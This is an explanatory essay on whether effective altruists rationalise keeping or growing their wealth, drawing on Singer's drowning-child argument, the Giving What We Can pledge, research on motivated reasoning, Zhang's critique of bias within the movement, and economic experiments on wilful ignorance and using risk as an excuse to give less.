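# Whether effective altruists rationalise getting rich: motivated reasoning and self-interest in moral decisions about money

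## What effective altruism asks people to do with money

Effective altruism (EA) is the project and movement of using evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible with a given amount of money or time. Its followers pay for malaria nets, lobby food companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, and work to reduce the risk of human extinction. Many give away a fixed share of their income. But EA can also give people good reasons to take a highly paid job, keep capital invested or pay someone else to do the housework, all of which would suit someone who simply wanted to be rich. This raises the suspicion that some followers accept the moral argument partly because they like its conclusions.

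The name "effective altruism" dates from 3 December 2011, when seventeen people involved in founding the Centre for Effective Altruism chose it. One of them, the philosopher William MacAskill, later defined it more exactly in *The Definition of Effective Altruism* (2019) as using evidence and careful reasoning to work out how to maximise the good "with a given unit of resources", and then using the findings to try to improve the world. He provisionally takes "the good" to mean wellbeing, with everyone's counting equally. Pummer and MacAskill (2019), in *Effective Altruism*, add that one must do this without violating moral constraints, so stealing for charity falls outside the project.

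Because it refers to a "given unit", MacAskill's definition covers making money go further but not devoting more money to doing good. It contains no duty to sacrifice anything, and MacAskill had several reasons for leaving that out. In a 2015 survey of the movement's leaders, 80 per cent opposed a sacrifice component and 12.5 per cent wanted one. Ordinary members were divided. In a 2017 survey of 1,843 of them, 56.5 per cent thought of effective altruism more as a duty or obligation and 37.7 per cent more as an opportunity. A definition without a duty also puts fewer people off. That seems a sensible way to build a broad movement, but it leaves people to decide for themselves how much to give.

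### Singer's argument

The best-known answer to that question is much less relaxed. Singer (1972), in *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, wrote while nine million refugees from East Bengal were short of food, shelter and medicine. The Australian philosopher's argument is short:

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it.
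3. Well-off people can prevent some of this suffering by giving to relief funds, and the new clothes or new car they would go without are not of comparable importance.

So they ought to give the money, and they do wrong if they keep it. Singer compares this to seeing a child drowning in a shallow pond. Anyone walking past ought to wade in, even if it means getting their clothes muddy. Singer argues that distance makes no difference once relief workers can get help to a stranger ten thousand miles away. He says the presence of other bystanders makes no difference either, because a crowd doing nothing around the pond would not excuse anybody in it.

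Singer also rejects the argument that I need give only £5 because the refugees would have enough if everyone in my position gave that much. That conclusion would follow only if everyone else actually gave £5, and they don't.

On the strong principle above, people should give until a further gift would hurt them and their dependents as much as it would help the recipients, which would leave them nearly as poor as the refugees. Singer believes this principle is correct, but also offers a moderate one, on which we must prevent very bad things unless we would have to sacrifice something morally significant. Even the moderate principle would end most spending on luxuries, but somebody who sincerely thinks fashionable clothes are morally significant could keep buying them. In a later postscript, Singer conceded that the moderate principle was too weak, because letting readers decide for themselves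 what counts as significant "makes it too easy for the duty of benevolence to be avoided".

### The objection that this is too demanding

Philosophers have spent fifty years looking for a limit to what the pond argument demands. The usual complaint, the demandingness objection, is that a moral theory is wrong if it forbids you an evening of television whenever you could do more good at a food bank. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* also sets out a more specific reply. Suppose you pass the drowning child while carrying a donation that will save two lives and cannot wait. If rescue and charity were the same kind of duty, you should walk on, but many people think you should stop. If they are right, the duty to rescue someone in front of you is separate from the duty to give, and stronger, so the verdict on the pond does not fully carry over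 to charity. This is a good reply, but it only reduces how much people are obliged to give.

Another proposal, from the philosopher Liam Murphy, is that each person owes only the share they would owe if everyone did their part. This makes something like the £5 argument work, but it has a drawback. On this view, if two people could save a life for $10 each and one refuses, the other has no duty to spend $20.

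Sobel argues in *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection* that the complaint that a morality demands too much presupposes its own answer. Suppose Joe has two healthy kidneys and Sally will die without one of them. People feel that a morality which makes Joe give up a kidney demands too much of him, but not that a morality which lets him keep it demands too much of Sally. Since Sally loses far more, the size of the loss cannot explain the difference. Anyone who finds the objection compelling must already think that the losses morality requires count for more than the losses it allows.

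Sobel mentions but declines to use a cruder argument, which dismisses the feeling that morality asks too much as "masked self-interest among the well to do". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces a similar charge to a 1993 work by Wilson, that people who want permission to do less may be defending a privileged position. The accusation of rationalising is therefore older than effective altruism, and it was aimed at people who rejected conclusions like Singer's. Singer made a version of it too. He observed that many people who said aid was the government's job did not seem to take any political action as a result. He also replied that anyone who believed famine relief was futile without population control should give to population control instead.

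### The 10% pledge

In practice the movement settled on a figure far below Singer's. Giving What We Can, a charity that began in Oxford in 2009, invites people to pledge at least a tenth of what they earn, until retirement or for life, to whichever organisations can use it most effectively to improve others' lives. Giving What We Can's *The 🔸10% Pledge* counts 11,222 pledgers in 118 countries in 2026. They choose the charities themselves. The pledge has no legal force. The charity's *Pledge to give* describes it as "enforced solely by your own conscience", and pledgers can resign by filling in a form. Some do drop out, and *GWWC's 2025 impact evaluation* reports that they do so faster than the charity once estimated. The charity directly sees the giving of only about 30 per cent of pledgers, according to its *Announcing our 2026 strategy*.

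Giving What We Can's *Why is the 🔸10% Pledge 10%?* gives a practical reason for choosing a tenth, that it is significant but within reach of most people in wealthy countries, and a historical one, the Jewish and Christian tithe. The tenth is a minimum, and many members give more. Still, a pledger who earns $100,000 and gives $10,000 keeps $90,000, far more than they could keep under Singer's strong principle. The charity also offers the Further Pledge, which is closer to Singer's view, for people who will give away everything above a living allowance. Twenty-two people have taken it, about one for every 500 who took the ordinary pledge. The ratio suggests that few people want to make that promise in public, though others may live that way without signing anything.

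Two details of the pledge leave room for judgement. First, the early wording covered only poverty in developing countries, but the organisation opened it to all causes in late 2014, according to the forum post *Giving What We Can*. This follows from the movement's principles, but it means pledgers now have to judge between very different causes, perhaps including one a friend works on. Second, the basic promise concerns income. Someone with a salary of $100,000 and $5 million in shares that they do not sell would give a tenth of their salary, $10,000, which is 0.2 per cent of the value of the shares. Giving What We Can has an optional wealth pledge for such cases, under which people give a percentage of their income or of their wealth, whichever is more. At the suggested rate of 2.5 per cent, the same person would give $125,000.

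### Where the temptation comes from

People who think they are morally required to give only 2 per cent can give that and spend the rest without having to justify it. The choice is harder for someone who finds Singer convincing but would also like a nice house. They can give enough to make a painful sacrifice, keep the money and believe they are doing wrong, or find an argument that keeping it, at least for now, is what the refugees and the malaria patients would want. They have a strong motive to believe such an argument, because it lets them keep the money without feeling guilty.

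Ellis (2018) wrote in a blog post with the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel that rationalisation, like crime, needs a motive and an opportunity, and that ethics provides plenty of both. Effective altruism provides an unusual amount of opportunity. MacAskill describes it as open in principle to any means that does not violate a constraint. Unlike a monk's vow of poverty, it has no list of forbidden possessions that would rule out a sports car. Effective altruists instead rely on estimates of what does the most good, which are uncertain enough that people can adjust them to suit themselves.

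Singer's paper already contains the argument that giving less now can mean giving more in total. Singer allows that people who wear themselves out through overwork will do less good, and that a country giving away 40 per cent of its national product might shrink its economy so much that it would have given more in absolute terms at 25 per cent. He thought this second point academic, since rich countries then regarded 1 per cent as acceptable. But the same reasoning applies just as well to a person with a salary and a brokerage account.

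None of this makes the reasoning false. In *The Demandingness Objection*, utilitarians likewise argue that nobody can work all the time to help others without burning out. Schubert and Caviola (2024), in *Effective Altruism and the Human Mind*, argue that extreme sacrifice is likely to defeat itself, both because people burn out and because few would want to join such a punishing project. They recommend keeping two budgets, one spent entirely on whatever does the most good and the other on anything the person likes. This plan has the advantage of removing much of the need to rationalise, because people can take a holiday without justifying it as an investment in productivity. Its weakness is that Schubert and Caviola give no general figure for the altruistic budget. They say that people must work out what they are comfortable with, which is also what a selfish person would consider.

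There are five arguments on which a moral and a selfish motive can agree about money:

- Earn more: a person in a lucrative career can pay for more good work than they could do themselves, an idea known as earning to give.
- Take larger risks: the thousandth million does little for its owner but may do nearly as much for charity as the first, so a donor should accept gambles that a cautious investor would refuse.
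- Give later: invested money grows, so a patient donor may have much more to give in twenty years.
- Spend on oneself: a cleaner, a flat near the office or a proper rest may buy working hours that are worth more to the world than their price.
- Hold the employer's shares: an employee who believes in an AI company can keep their equity (shares, or options to buy them) and have more to donate if it rises.

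Most effective altruists do not live by all five. Earning to give was the most common career plan in a 2015 survey that MacAskill cites, but only 36 per cent of respondents chose it.

### Lying, bias and convenience

Suppose an engineer called Nina tells her friends that well-off people should give away a third of their income, and then gets a large bonus. If she keeps all of it and goes on preaching the rule, she is a hypocrite, because she professes a standard she knows she is not following. If she has not decided yet, but reads every article in favour of investing first and skims the ones against because she wants to keep the money, she is engaged in motivated reasoning. This means that the wish for a conclusion affects how someone looks for, weighs or remembers evidence, usually without their noticing. If she keeps the bonus because money makes her feel safe, but explains that she is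 holding it to give more later, and believes this, she is rationalising, which means producing reasons for a choice that something else drove.

Motivated reasoning and rationalisation usually occur together. In *Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought*, Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2016) include motivated reasoning in their definition of rationalisation. A person rationalises when something like self-interest makes them favour a conclusion and then biases how they search for and assess justifications for it. Hypocrisy is different because hypocrites know they are being insincere. Schwitzgebel's blog post *A Theory of Rationalization* (2015) sets four conditions for rationalisation: the person believes the claim, tries to justify it, comes to accept the justification as their grounds, and in fact holds the belief because of something very different. *Rationalization as performative pretense*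 gives an everyday example involving money, in which someone justifies understating their income this year by saying they paid too much tax last year.

Critics of rich altruists tend to confuse three claims that need different evidence: that the person is lying, that the person is sincere but biased, and that the argument is sound and merely convenient. To show that Nina is lying, a critic has to show that she does not believe what she says about giving later, perhaps with a private message or a spending plan that leaves nothing to give. To show that she is biased, the critic has to show something about how she came to believe it, for instance that she dismissed an equally good argument that would have cost her the bonus. Whether the argument is sound depends on investment returns, on what charities will need in twenty years and on the odds that Nina will still want to give by then. Only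 the last of these is a fact about Nina, so a critic could settle most of the question without knowing her.

A critic cannot consistently claim both that Nina does not believe her argument and that she has fooled herself into believing it. She could, however, be biased and still have a sound argument. Schwitzgebel (2007) points out in *What is "Rationalization"?* that a person can rationalise with a flawless justification if they use it for the wrong motives. Evidence of Nina's bias would therefore not refute her argument, and the argument's soundness would not rule out bias. The convenience of her conclusion does not settle whether she is biased or whether her argument is sound, but it is a reason to check the argument more carefully than if it had left her poorer.

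"Poorer" should cover status and belonging as well as money, because self-interest includes all three. The 10% pledge is public, and pledgers can display a small orange diamond on social media. Giving What We Can justifies the publicity by saying that visible giving inspires others to give, which is plausible. Visible giving also earns the giver admiration from people whose opinion the giver probably cares about. Schubert and Caviola expect people whose friends mostly hold effective altruist norms to be much more inclined to adopt them. A researcher on a modest salary at an effective altruist charity may gain no money from the movement's arguments, but rejecting those arguments would make it awkward to keep their friends, reputation and job. The desire for status can also make people more generous. Nina might give the whole bonus away mainly because her friends would hear about it.

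## How motivated reasoning enters a moral calculation

Nina can believe that keeping her bonus is best for malaria patients only if she finds reasons that look good to her. This limit is central to *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990), an influential review by the psychologist Ziva Kunda. Kunda argued that people who want a conclusion still try to be rational. They look for a case that "would persuade a dispassionate observer", and give the conclusion up if they can't build one.

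Wishes seem to change beliefs moderately. Kunda cites a 1959 experiment in which Festinger and Carlsmith induced people to describe a dull task as very enjoyable. Those people then rated it 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5, which was higher than the usual rating of about −0.45 but well short of what they had said aloud. In another study, extraverts who had come to think that introversion brings academic success rated themselves as less extraverted than before, but still extraverted. Nina's wish might likewise change her view from giving a third of the bonus now to giving it in ten years, but it probably wouldn't convince her that malaria is harmless.

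Kunda also separates the goal of being accurate from the goal of reaching a particular answer, though a person can have both. In a 1976 experiment, people who expected to date one of three strangers watched a tape of the three talking. They paid more attention to their future date and remembered more about that person, but they also liked that person more. Kunda's explanation is that they wanted to know what the person was like, so they watched more closely, but they also wanted the person to be nice, and this biased what they saw. An effective altruist who spends a month on a spreadsheet could have both goals too, so hard work on a question is weak evidence of impartiality.

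### From a wish to a sincere belief

Motivated reasoning starts with a preferred conclusion and seems to need a personal stake. *Good News Is Not a Sufficient Condition for Motivated Reasoning* (2024) found that over 1,500 participants, given good and bad news about matters such as cancer survival rates and infant mortality, showed no tendency to trust the good news more. Nina has two personal stakes, since she wants the money and wants to keep thinking of herself as generous.

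Nina then looks for evidence. She might search for "reasons to invest before donating" and never search for the opposite. She might also think first of the charity that wasted a friend's donation. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) reports that people on average prefer information that suits them, but that the size of the preference varies a lot between studies. People sometimes seek out unwelcome arguments, if only to prepare a rebuttal.

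The evidence is clearer on how people judge an argument once they have encountered it. Dawson, Gilovich and Regan argue in *Motivated Reasoning and Performance on the Wason Selection Task* that people ask "Can I believe this?" of a claim they welcome and "Must I believe this?" of one they don't. People can answer yes to the first question for almost any claim, but to the second for only a few.

One experiment gave 44 Cornell students a logic puzzle about the hypothesis that everyone with low emotionality dies early. The students saw four cards, each representing one person, with temperament on one side and age of death on the other. The visible sides read "low emotionality", "high emotionality", "early death" and "late death". Testing the hypothesis requires turning over "low emotionality" and "late death", because only those cards could reveal an exception. Most people miss the "late death"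 card. Of the students whose own temperament the hypothesis linked to early death, 46 per cent chose the correct two cards, compared with 10 per cent of the others.

So the threatened students reasoned better. The study was small, but a second one, which used an unpleasant stereotype instead of early death, gave a similar result. The findings suggest that motivated reasoners are able to find flaws, but do so mainly in arguments they dislike. Nina may notice that an argument for giving now relies on a shaky forecast, but miss an equally shaky forecast in the argument for giving later.

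Nina also decides when to stop looking for information. *Motivated Stopping and Motivated Continuation* compares this to buying a house, where the buyer decides how many houses to see before choosing. Chen and Heese (2026), in *Fishing for Good News*, found that people with a selfish motive tended to stop gathering information once it indicated that selfishness was harmless, and to continue when it indicated harm. Suppose Nina asks up to four friends, one at a time, whether she should invest the bonus first, and stops at the first yes. If each friend is equally likely to say yes or no, she has a 15 in 16 chance of ending on a yes.

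This misleads her if she forgets the earlier noes instead of counting them, and there is some evidence that people do forget. *The Dynamics of Motivated Beliefs* reports that positive feedback had a lasting effect on people's beliefs, while the effect of negative feedback faded, and that people recalled the two unequally. But forgetting is probably a minor part of the process in general, since Hutmacher and colleagues describe the average effect of preferences on memory as small. Stopping early may also do less damage than it appears to. Chen and Heese found no evidence that the selfish motive left other people worse off. They suggest that the continued search for good news was the reason, since someone who keeps looking after bad news may learn more than someone who would have acted straight away.

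At the end, Nina remembers that she read several articles, asked her friends and found a good argument. She isn't lying when she says so. *The Mechanics of Motivated Reasoning* (Epley and Gilovich, 2016) calls the results of this process "biased beliefs that feel objective".

Motivated reasoning also depends on the order of events. Conversable Economist's *what are motivated beliefs* (2016) describes a study in which people read about a trial and judged whether the accused was guilty. Those who learned beforehand that they would play the prosecutor saw more evidence of guilt, and those who expected to play the defence saw less. Similarly, Kunda reports that telling people they would have to justify their verdict reduced bias only if they heard this before they saw the evidence. Nina would therefore do better to think about investing and giving before the bonus arrives.

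A serious difficulty with all this research is that people often want something to be true when they already believe it for other reasons. If Nina has long thought that patient investors do more good, she will find the articles on her side more convincing even if she has no interest in the money. Hutmacher and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Celniker and Ditto that measured people's beliefs and wishes separately before they judged a study's methods. Both beliefs and wishes contributed to the bias. But even measuring them separately may not fully distinguish their effects, since people can believe things because they want to.

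### Choosing among respectable reasons

Someone can get what they want without any false beliefs, as long as decent people disagree about what is right. Ridout (2020), in *A Model of Justification*, gives a mathematical account of how. The decision-maker has a private ranking of the options, and also has in mind a set of rankings that a good and reasonable person might hold. An option is justifiable if at least one of those respectable rankings puts it first among the options on offer. The decision-maker picks the justifiable option that they privately like best. For a set of available options *A*, the rule is:

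- *M(A)* = every option in *A* that some respectable ranking puts first
- *c(A)* = the option in *M(A)* that stands highest in the private ranking

Ridout illustrates this with a 1979 experiment by Snyder and colleagues. People chose between two rooms showing films, one empty and one with a person in a wheelchair already in it. They usually chose the empty room when the films were different, but usually didn't when both rooms showed the same film.

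Suppose a man's private ranking is film 1 alone, then film 2 alone, then film 1 with the stranger. He thinks that no decent person would rather watch film 1 alone than watch it with the stranger, because the only reason would be to avoid someone disabled. But a decent person could like either film better. His choices then come out like this:

| Options on offer | Justifiable options | His choice |
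|---|---|---|
| Film 1 alone, film 2 alone | Both | Film 1 alone |
| Film 1 alone, film 1 with the stranger | Film 1 with the stranger | Film 1 with the stranger |
| Film 2 alone, film 1 with the stranger | Both | Film 2 alone |

These choices form a cycle that no single ranking could produce. He chooses film 1 alone over film 2 alone, film 2 alone over film 1 with the stranger, and film 1 with the stranger over film 1 alone. If all three options are on offer, he cannot justify film 1 alone, so he chooses film 2 alone. He gives up his favourite film to avoid the stranger, and can tell himself that he chose because of the film.

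The same rule applies to Nina's bonus. Say she would most like to spend it, would next prefer to invest it and give later, and would least like to give it away now. She thinks no decent person in her position would prefer spending it to giving it away, so if those are the only two options she has thought of, she gives it away. Then she reads a respectable case for investing first. She still thinks spending is unjustifiable, but she now believes a decent person could choose to invest, so she invests. Her private preferences haven't changed, but she keeps money she would otherwise have given to charity, and she would have done so whether or not the argument was correct.

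A sincere believer in patient giving would also have invested, so this one choice doesn't show whether Nina is rationalising. Motivated reasoning shows up across several choices, when a person's reasons change but the result stays the same. Ridout applies the model to a hiring study in which people favoured a man over a woman for a traditionally male job, citing education when he had more of it and experience when he had more of that. Ridout allows that people may be justifying themselves to onlookers or to their own "better selves", so the model could describe a hypocrite, who doesn't believe the reasons they give, as well as a rationaliser, who does.

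### How small errors multiply

The estimates that effective altruists rely on give a wish many places to enter. Suppose a charity that texts parents about vaccinations offers Nina a well-paid job, and she wants to know how much good its next campaign would do. She multiplies eight numbers:

- 100,000 parents are on the list.
- 80 per cent of the phone numbers work.
- 50 per cent of those parents read the message.
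- 20 per cent of the readers would otherwise miss the appointment.
- 25 per cent of those go because of the text.
- One death is averted for every 100 extra children vaccinated.
- Each death averted adds 60 years of life.
- There is a 50 per cent chance that nobody else would have sent the messages.

The answer is 600 years of life. Suppose Nina wants the job and makes each of the eight figures 10 per cent more favourable. She assumes, for example, that 88 per cent of the numbers work, 55 per cent of parents read the text, and each death averted adds 66 years. None of these would look odd to a reviewer. But 1.1 to the power of eight is 2.14, so the campaign now appears to add 1,286 years.

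Honest mistakes would mostly cancel out. If four of the figures were 10 per cent too high and four 10 per cent too low, the answer would be 576, which is 4 per cent too low. If each error were equally likely to go either way, the chance of all eight favouring the job would be 1 in 256.

The distortion is worse in a comparison. If Nina also shades eight figures down by 10 per cent for a job she doesn't want, her estimate of that job's value falls to 43 per cent of the true figure. The ratio between the two jobs is then wrong by a factor of five, so the job she wants would come out ahead even if it did only a quarter as much good. Inputs that both jobs share cancel out, however, and if the eight numbers were added instead of multiplied, shading each up by 10 per cent would raise the total by only 10 per cent. The main danger is in calculations that multiply many inputs, especially when those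 inputs are guesses.

In ordinary life, mistakes like this often get corrected. Hutmacher and colleagues give the example of believing you are a gifted athlete, which is pointless if trying to show it will quickly prove you wrong. Nina won't be corrected in this way, because she will never meet the child who would have been vaccinated anyway, or find out for certain whether another charity would have sent the texts.

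In a comment under a blog article, a consultant recalled working in the 1990s for a start-up that was developing a medical device. The company never pressured the consultant and had no right to review publications in advance, but it paid well and provided good dinners and trips to nice places. The consultant published an analysis of whether the device was worth its cost. Rereading it about a decade later, the consultant saw that nearly every choice and estimate leaned slightly towards the device. Peer reviewers had missed this because each estimate was reasonable, and the consultant had felt objective throughout. One person's recollection isn't evidence of how common such bias is, but it does show that bias can occur without dishonesty and that checking the inputs one at a time may not catch it.

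### Zhang's critique of effective altruism

Linchuan Zhang, a researcher at the effective altruist organisation Rethink Priorities, used the consultant's story in a 2021 critique of the movement. Zhang thought motivated reasoning was common nearly everywhere, from public health to religion, and saw no reason to exempt effective altruists. If anything, in Zhang's view, they had strong ideological reasons to expect certain answers and little feedback to show when those answers were wrong.

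Zhang did not treat errors alone as evidence of bias, since everybody makes them. If motivated reasoning were common, though, errors should lean towards what an organisation wanted to find, and more careful analysis should usually lower its estimated impact. Zhang offered several examples:

- Effective altruist organisations' assessments of their own work rarely if ever concluded that it wasn't worth the money.
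- 80,000 Hours, a career advice charity, had claimed credit for some people's changes of career. When an analyst at the foundation Open Philanthropy asked more detailed questions, some of them gave it a much smaller role.
- Giving What We Can had put its yearly drop-out rate at 5 per cent, which was too low.
- An outside review of ALLFED, which plans how to feed people after a global disaster, produced lower figures than the charity's own.

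These examples fit the theory, but Zhang admitted choosing them while looking for support. Zhang had not read most of the internal assessments closely, and granted that favourable results could also mean the organisations were unusually good. The ALLFED review still found a large impact, and the charity was open to criticism partly because it had published a calculation. Zhang concluded that there was strong evidence of some motivated reasoning in the movement, but only some probability that it was common.

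### Who makes the arguments

Zhang's separate point about selection would hold even if everybody reasoned perfectly well. A friend in cryptocurrency trading had remarked that most start-ups in the business made sense only if bitcoin rose at least fivefold. People who expected that joined them, and people who didn't worked elsewhere. Anyone who asked the industry about bitcoin would therefore hear from optimists. (Zhang disclosed having more than 90 per cent of their own wealth in cryptocurrency.)

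This effect can be large. Suppose 100 people estimate the value of a project that is really worth $100 million, and their honest errors have a standard deviation of $30 million. If the ten most optimistic people go to work on it, their average estimate will be around $150 million. An outsider who consults only the staff will then get a figure about 50 per cent too high, even if none of them is biased.

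Zhang applied this to careers. The people who argue most prominently that working at effective altruist organisations does a lot of good tend to work at them. Zhang still believed the conclusion, but thought the movement should acknowledge that it comes largely from people who work at those organisations. A skewed membership isn't enough to cause the problem. For example, it wouldn't matter if every leader had the same star sign, because star signs have nothing to do with which charities are best.

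When the decision is about money, the choice of adviser can bias the advice in either direction. People who find earning to give persuasive are more likely to have a career in finance to recommend to others. Charity staff depend on this year's donations, so they have an interest in telling Nina to give now. She would need to hear from both, and preferably also from somebody who gains nothing either way.

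### Replies to Zhang

The best reply is that honest organisations would produce much of the same evidence. Suppose a charity makes rough estimates for twenty projects and picks the two with the highest scores. Those two are probably better than average, but errors in their favour probably also helped them come top, so a careful review will tend to lower their scores. Statisticians call this the optimiser's curse, and it can happen without wishful thinking. Zhang accepted the point. One way to tell this from bias would be to watch how a charity's estimates change when it re-examines its own work. Unbiased staff should revise them towards the truth, even if slowly, while biased staff should drift back towards the answer they wanted.

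Others disputed the facts. A grantmaker at Open Philanthropy replied that their investigations of AI projects usually found the projects nearly as likely to do harm as good, which a funder looking for good news would not want to hear. Another reply was that effective altruists earn status by attacking the movement's popular views. That should weaken the pressure to agree, although it also gives people a motive to criticise.

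It isn't always obvious which conclusion is the convenient one. One effective altruist who moved from development economics to AI policy described looking hard for arguments for staying, because moving meant losing experience, contacts and the admiration of people outside the movement. A reader replied that the movement's jobs and prestige mostly favoured moving. Both accounts are plausible, and a critic who knew only the decision could have called either choice self-serving.

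A year later, Zhang judged the critique more harshly than most of its readers had. He thought it wrongly treated effective altruists as a single group, since a small number of people made the most important decisions and had written few of the analyses it criticised. He also thought it focused too much on what people did, when the movement's larger failures might lie in what it never tried. He knew of no important decision that had improved because of the critique.

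Another reply, from philosophy, is that a morality requiring the best available action leaves less room for excuses than ordinary morality, which permits many actions. This is true in theory, but people can still use their estimate of what is best as an excuse. One reader told Zhang that they had started eating more animal products because they thought abstaining used up willpower they needed for more important work, but they had never checked whether it did.

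## Experiments on people who want to keep money and feel moral

Economists have spent nearly twenty years studying how people avoid checking facts that might stop them from acting selfishly. They usually give people a few dollars, make it easy to avoid finding out how a choice affects somebody else, and count how many do so.

### Choosing not to know

Dana, Weber and Kuang published the best-known of these experiments in 2007. They were studying moral wiggle room, which is uncertainty or ambiguity that lets people act selfishly while still seeing themselves as fair. Spiekermann (2013), in *Four Types of Moral Wriggle Room*, gives the details. One participant, the "dictator", picks option A or option B, which decides what the dictator and an anonymous receiver take home. There are two possible sets of payments:

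| Option | If interests conflict | If interests agree |
|---|---|---|
| A | Dictator $6, receiver $1 | Dictator $6, receiver $5 |
| B | Dictator $5, receiver $5 | Dictator $5, receiver $1 |

When dictators knew that their interests conflicted with the receiver's, 74 per cent chose B, giving up $1 so that the receiver got $4 more. In another version, they knew only that there was an even chance of a conflict, and could click a button to find out for free. Forty-four per cent didn't click, and 86 per cent of those took A. Of those who clicked and found a conflict, 25 per cent took A.

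Taking A is reasonable for a dictator who hasn't clicked, because both options give the receiver $3 on average and A pays the dictator more. The harm comes from not clicking, because a dictator who looks and then acts fairly gets the receiver $5 in either case. On average, staying ignorant costs the receiver $2 and gains the dictator 50 cents. Similarly, investing the bonus might be a reasonable bet for Nina while she knows very little about what charities will need in ten years, but she could have found out more.

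Other researchers have repeated the result many times. Larson and Capra (2009), in *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, confirmed it with a double-blind design, which hides people's choices from the experimenters as well. Vu, Soraperra and colleagues (2023), in *Ignorance by choice*, combined 56 treatment effects from experiments of this type, covering 33,603 decisions by 6,531 participants. On average, 40 per cent of people showed wilful ignorance, meaning they avoided easily available information about how their choice affected others. Altruistic choices were 15.6 percentage points less common when people could avoid this information than when the experimenters provided it.

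Results vary widely around these averages. *Willful Ignorance in Social Decisions* (Grossman and Hua, 2025) collects figures from 14 published studies, in which between 16 and 73 per cent of people stayed ignorant, with a median of 44 per cent. Some of this variation makes sense, since people look more often when looking or being fair costs them less, and less often when they are short of time.

Other differences are harder to explain. In one experiment, ignorance fell sharply when people had to choose explicitly whether to look, instead of staying ignorant by default. Asking about the information on a separate screen reduced ignorance a lot in one study and made almost no difference in another. An experiment with Norwegian participants found no effect. Perhaps people avoid explicitly refusing to look because it feels worse than never getting round to it. But confused or lazy participants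 would also look more often when the screen made the choice obvious.

Exley and Kessler (2021), in *Information Avoidance and Image Concerns*, found a way to separate these explanations. In some sessions, another participant received the money that would normally have gone to the dictator. Dictators then had nothing to gain from either option, so those who still didn't look must have had a reason other than excusing a selfish choice.

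In three online studies, between 65 and 72 per cent of people avoided the information when their own money was at stake, and between 52 and 55 per cent avoided it when it wasn't. Among 222 students at the University of Pennsylvania, the figures were 62 and 41 per cent. Exley and Kessler, whose studies covered 4,626 people in all, conclude that the wish to look or feel good explains at most 19 to 34 per cent of the avoidance, whereas the usual method in earlier research would have given an estimate of over half. Inattention, laziness and confusion probably explain much of the rest. In a version where nobody's interests conflicted, avoidance fell from 47 to 25 per cent when people had to choose explicitly whether to look.

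This seriously weakens wilful ignorance as evidence of selfishness. If an effective altruist never looked up an awkward fact, the main reason may be that people often don't look things up. But selfishness also plays a part, and its effect was large enough to show up in all four studies.

Spiekermann also raises the possibility that some people sincerely care about fairness and believe it requires a sacrifice only when they know the sacrifice will help. That belief is convenient for donors, since hardly anyone knows for certain that a donation will help.

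Grossman and Hua mention people who avoid information about payoffs so that they won't be tempted to act selfishly, though this seems to be rare.

### Risk as an excuse

Donors usually can't find out in advance whether a gift will work, so they have to decide how much weight to give the risk that it won't. People give less when a donation is more likely to fail, which isn't in itself selfish, because a gift that might fail is worth less. In *Excusing Selfishness in Charitable Giving*, Exley (2016) tried to separate this response to risk from the use of risk as an excuse to give less.

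Exley recruited 100 Stanford undergraduates and first measured how much each of them valued money for the American Red Cross. The students chose repeatedly between $10 for themselves and an amount for the charity that rose from $0 to $30 in steps of $2. If a student switched to the charity at $16, Exley treated $16 for the Red Cross as worth the same to that student as $10 for themselves.

The students then valued gambles. A gamble for themselves paid $10 or nothing, and a gamble for the charity paid their personal equivalent, such as $16, or nothing. The chance of winning ranged from 5 to 95 per cent. Exley measured what each gamble was worth to a student by offering rising certain payments in its place and noting when the student switched to the payment. One decision, picked at random, counted for real money.

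The clever part was to vary who received the certain payment. If the gamble and the certain payment both went to the Red Cross, students couldn't keep the money and had no use for an excuse. But if the gamble was for the Red Cross and the certain payment was for them, they had a reason to find the gamble unattractive. Someone who merely disliked risk would mark the gamble down by the same percentage either way. This is how far the value of a gamble fell, compared with a sure win, when it had a 50 per cent chance of paying nothing:

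| Who gets the gamble | Who gets the certain payment | Fall in value |
|---|---|---|
| Student | Student | About 50% |
| Red Cross | Red Cross | About 50% |
| Student | Red Cross | 40% |
| Red Cross | Student | 60% |

The students treated the two kinds of risk almost identically until they had to choose between money for themselves and money for the charity. Then they became less willing to accept risk to the charity's money and more willing to accept risk to their own, and both changes meant they kept more money.

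The effect was most striking for small risks. A 5 per cent chance of failure reduced the value students placed on a charity gamble by 8 per cent when the alternative was a sure donation, but by 32 per cent when the alternative was cash for themselves. Consider a student who values $16 for the Red Cross as much as $10 for themselves. On those averages, they would treat a 95 per cent chance of the charity getting $16 as equal to a sure donation of $14.72, which is worth $9.20 in cash to them. Yet they would accept about $7 in cash in place of the gamble.

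Distrust wouldn't explain why the students became more tolerant of risk to their own winnings, even if they doubted that the Red Cross would use the money well or that the experimenter would pass it on. The pattern also appeared in a smaller study of 44 students, where the money went to another participant instead of a charity. Students who used risk as an excuse were more likely to avoid information in the Dana game, which suggests that some people are generally more inclined to make excuses.

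Exley's main results cover only 57 of the 100 students, because 42 wouldn't give up $10 even to send the Red Cross $30, and one gave inconsistent answers. Excluding these students makes the sample less like the general public but probably more like effective altruists, since those who remain cared about the charity.

The students also knew the exact odds, which donors almost never do. Garcia, Massoni and Villeval (2019), in *Ambiguity and Excuse-Driven Behavior in Charitable Giving*, tested whether vaguer odds make better excuses. They repeated Exley's design in France with 200 people, who could choose between a cancer charity, a food charity and Médecins sans Frontières. The chance of winning was either 50 per cent, somewhere between 25 and 75 per cent, or completely unknown. People gave less when the odds were vague, but they didn't make more excuses, so any uncertainty seems to be enough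 for an excuse.

The excuses were less consistent than in Exley's study. A gamble for the participant gained about 28 percentage points in value when the alternative was money for charity, or 30 points when the odds were vague. A gamble for the charity lost 9 points when the alternative was cash for the participant, or 7 when the odds were vague. But without the 71 participants who had never been willing to give up €10, those losses shrink to 3 and 1 points, which could easily be chance.

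The €30 limit on offers is a good reason to leave those 71 out. Suppose a man would give up €10 only if the charity got €60. The researchers would have to record his figure as €30. Consistent with his preferences, he would value a 50 per cent chance of €10 as much as €30 for the charity, but the calculation would count this as an excuse. But as Garcia and colleagues point out, leaving out the most selfish people probably also removes some of those readiest to make excuses. The finding that people are indulgent towards risks with their own money is safer, since the effect remains at 17 to 21 points without the 71.

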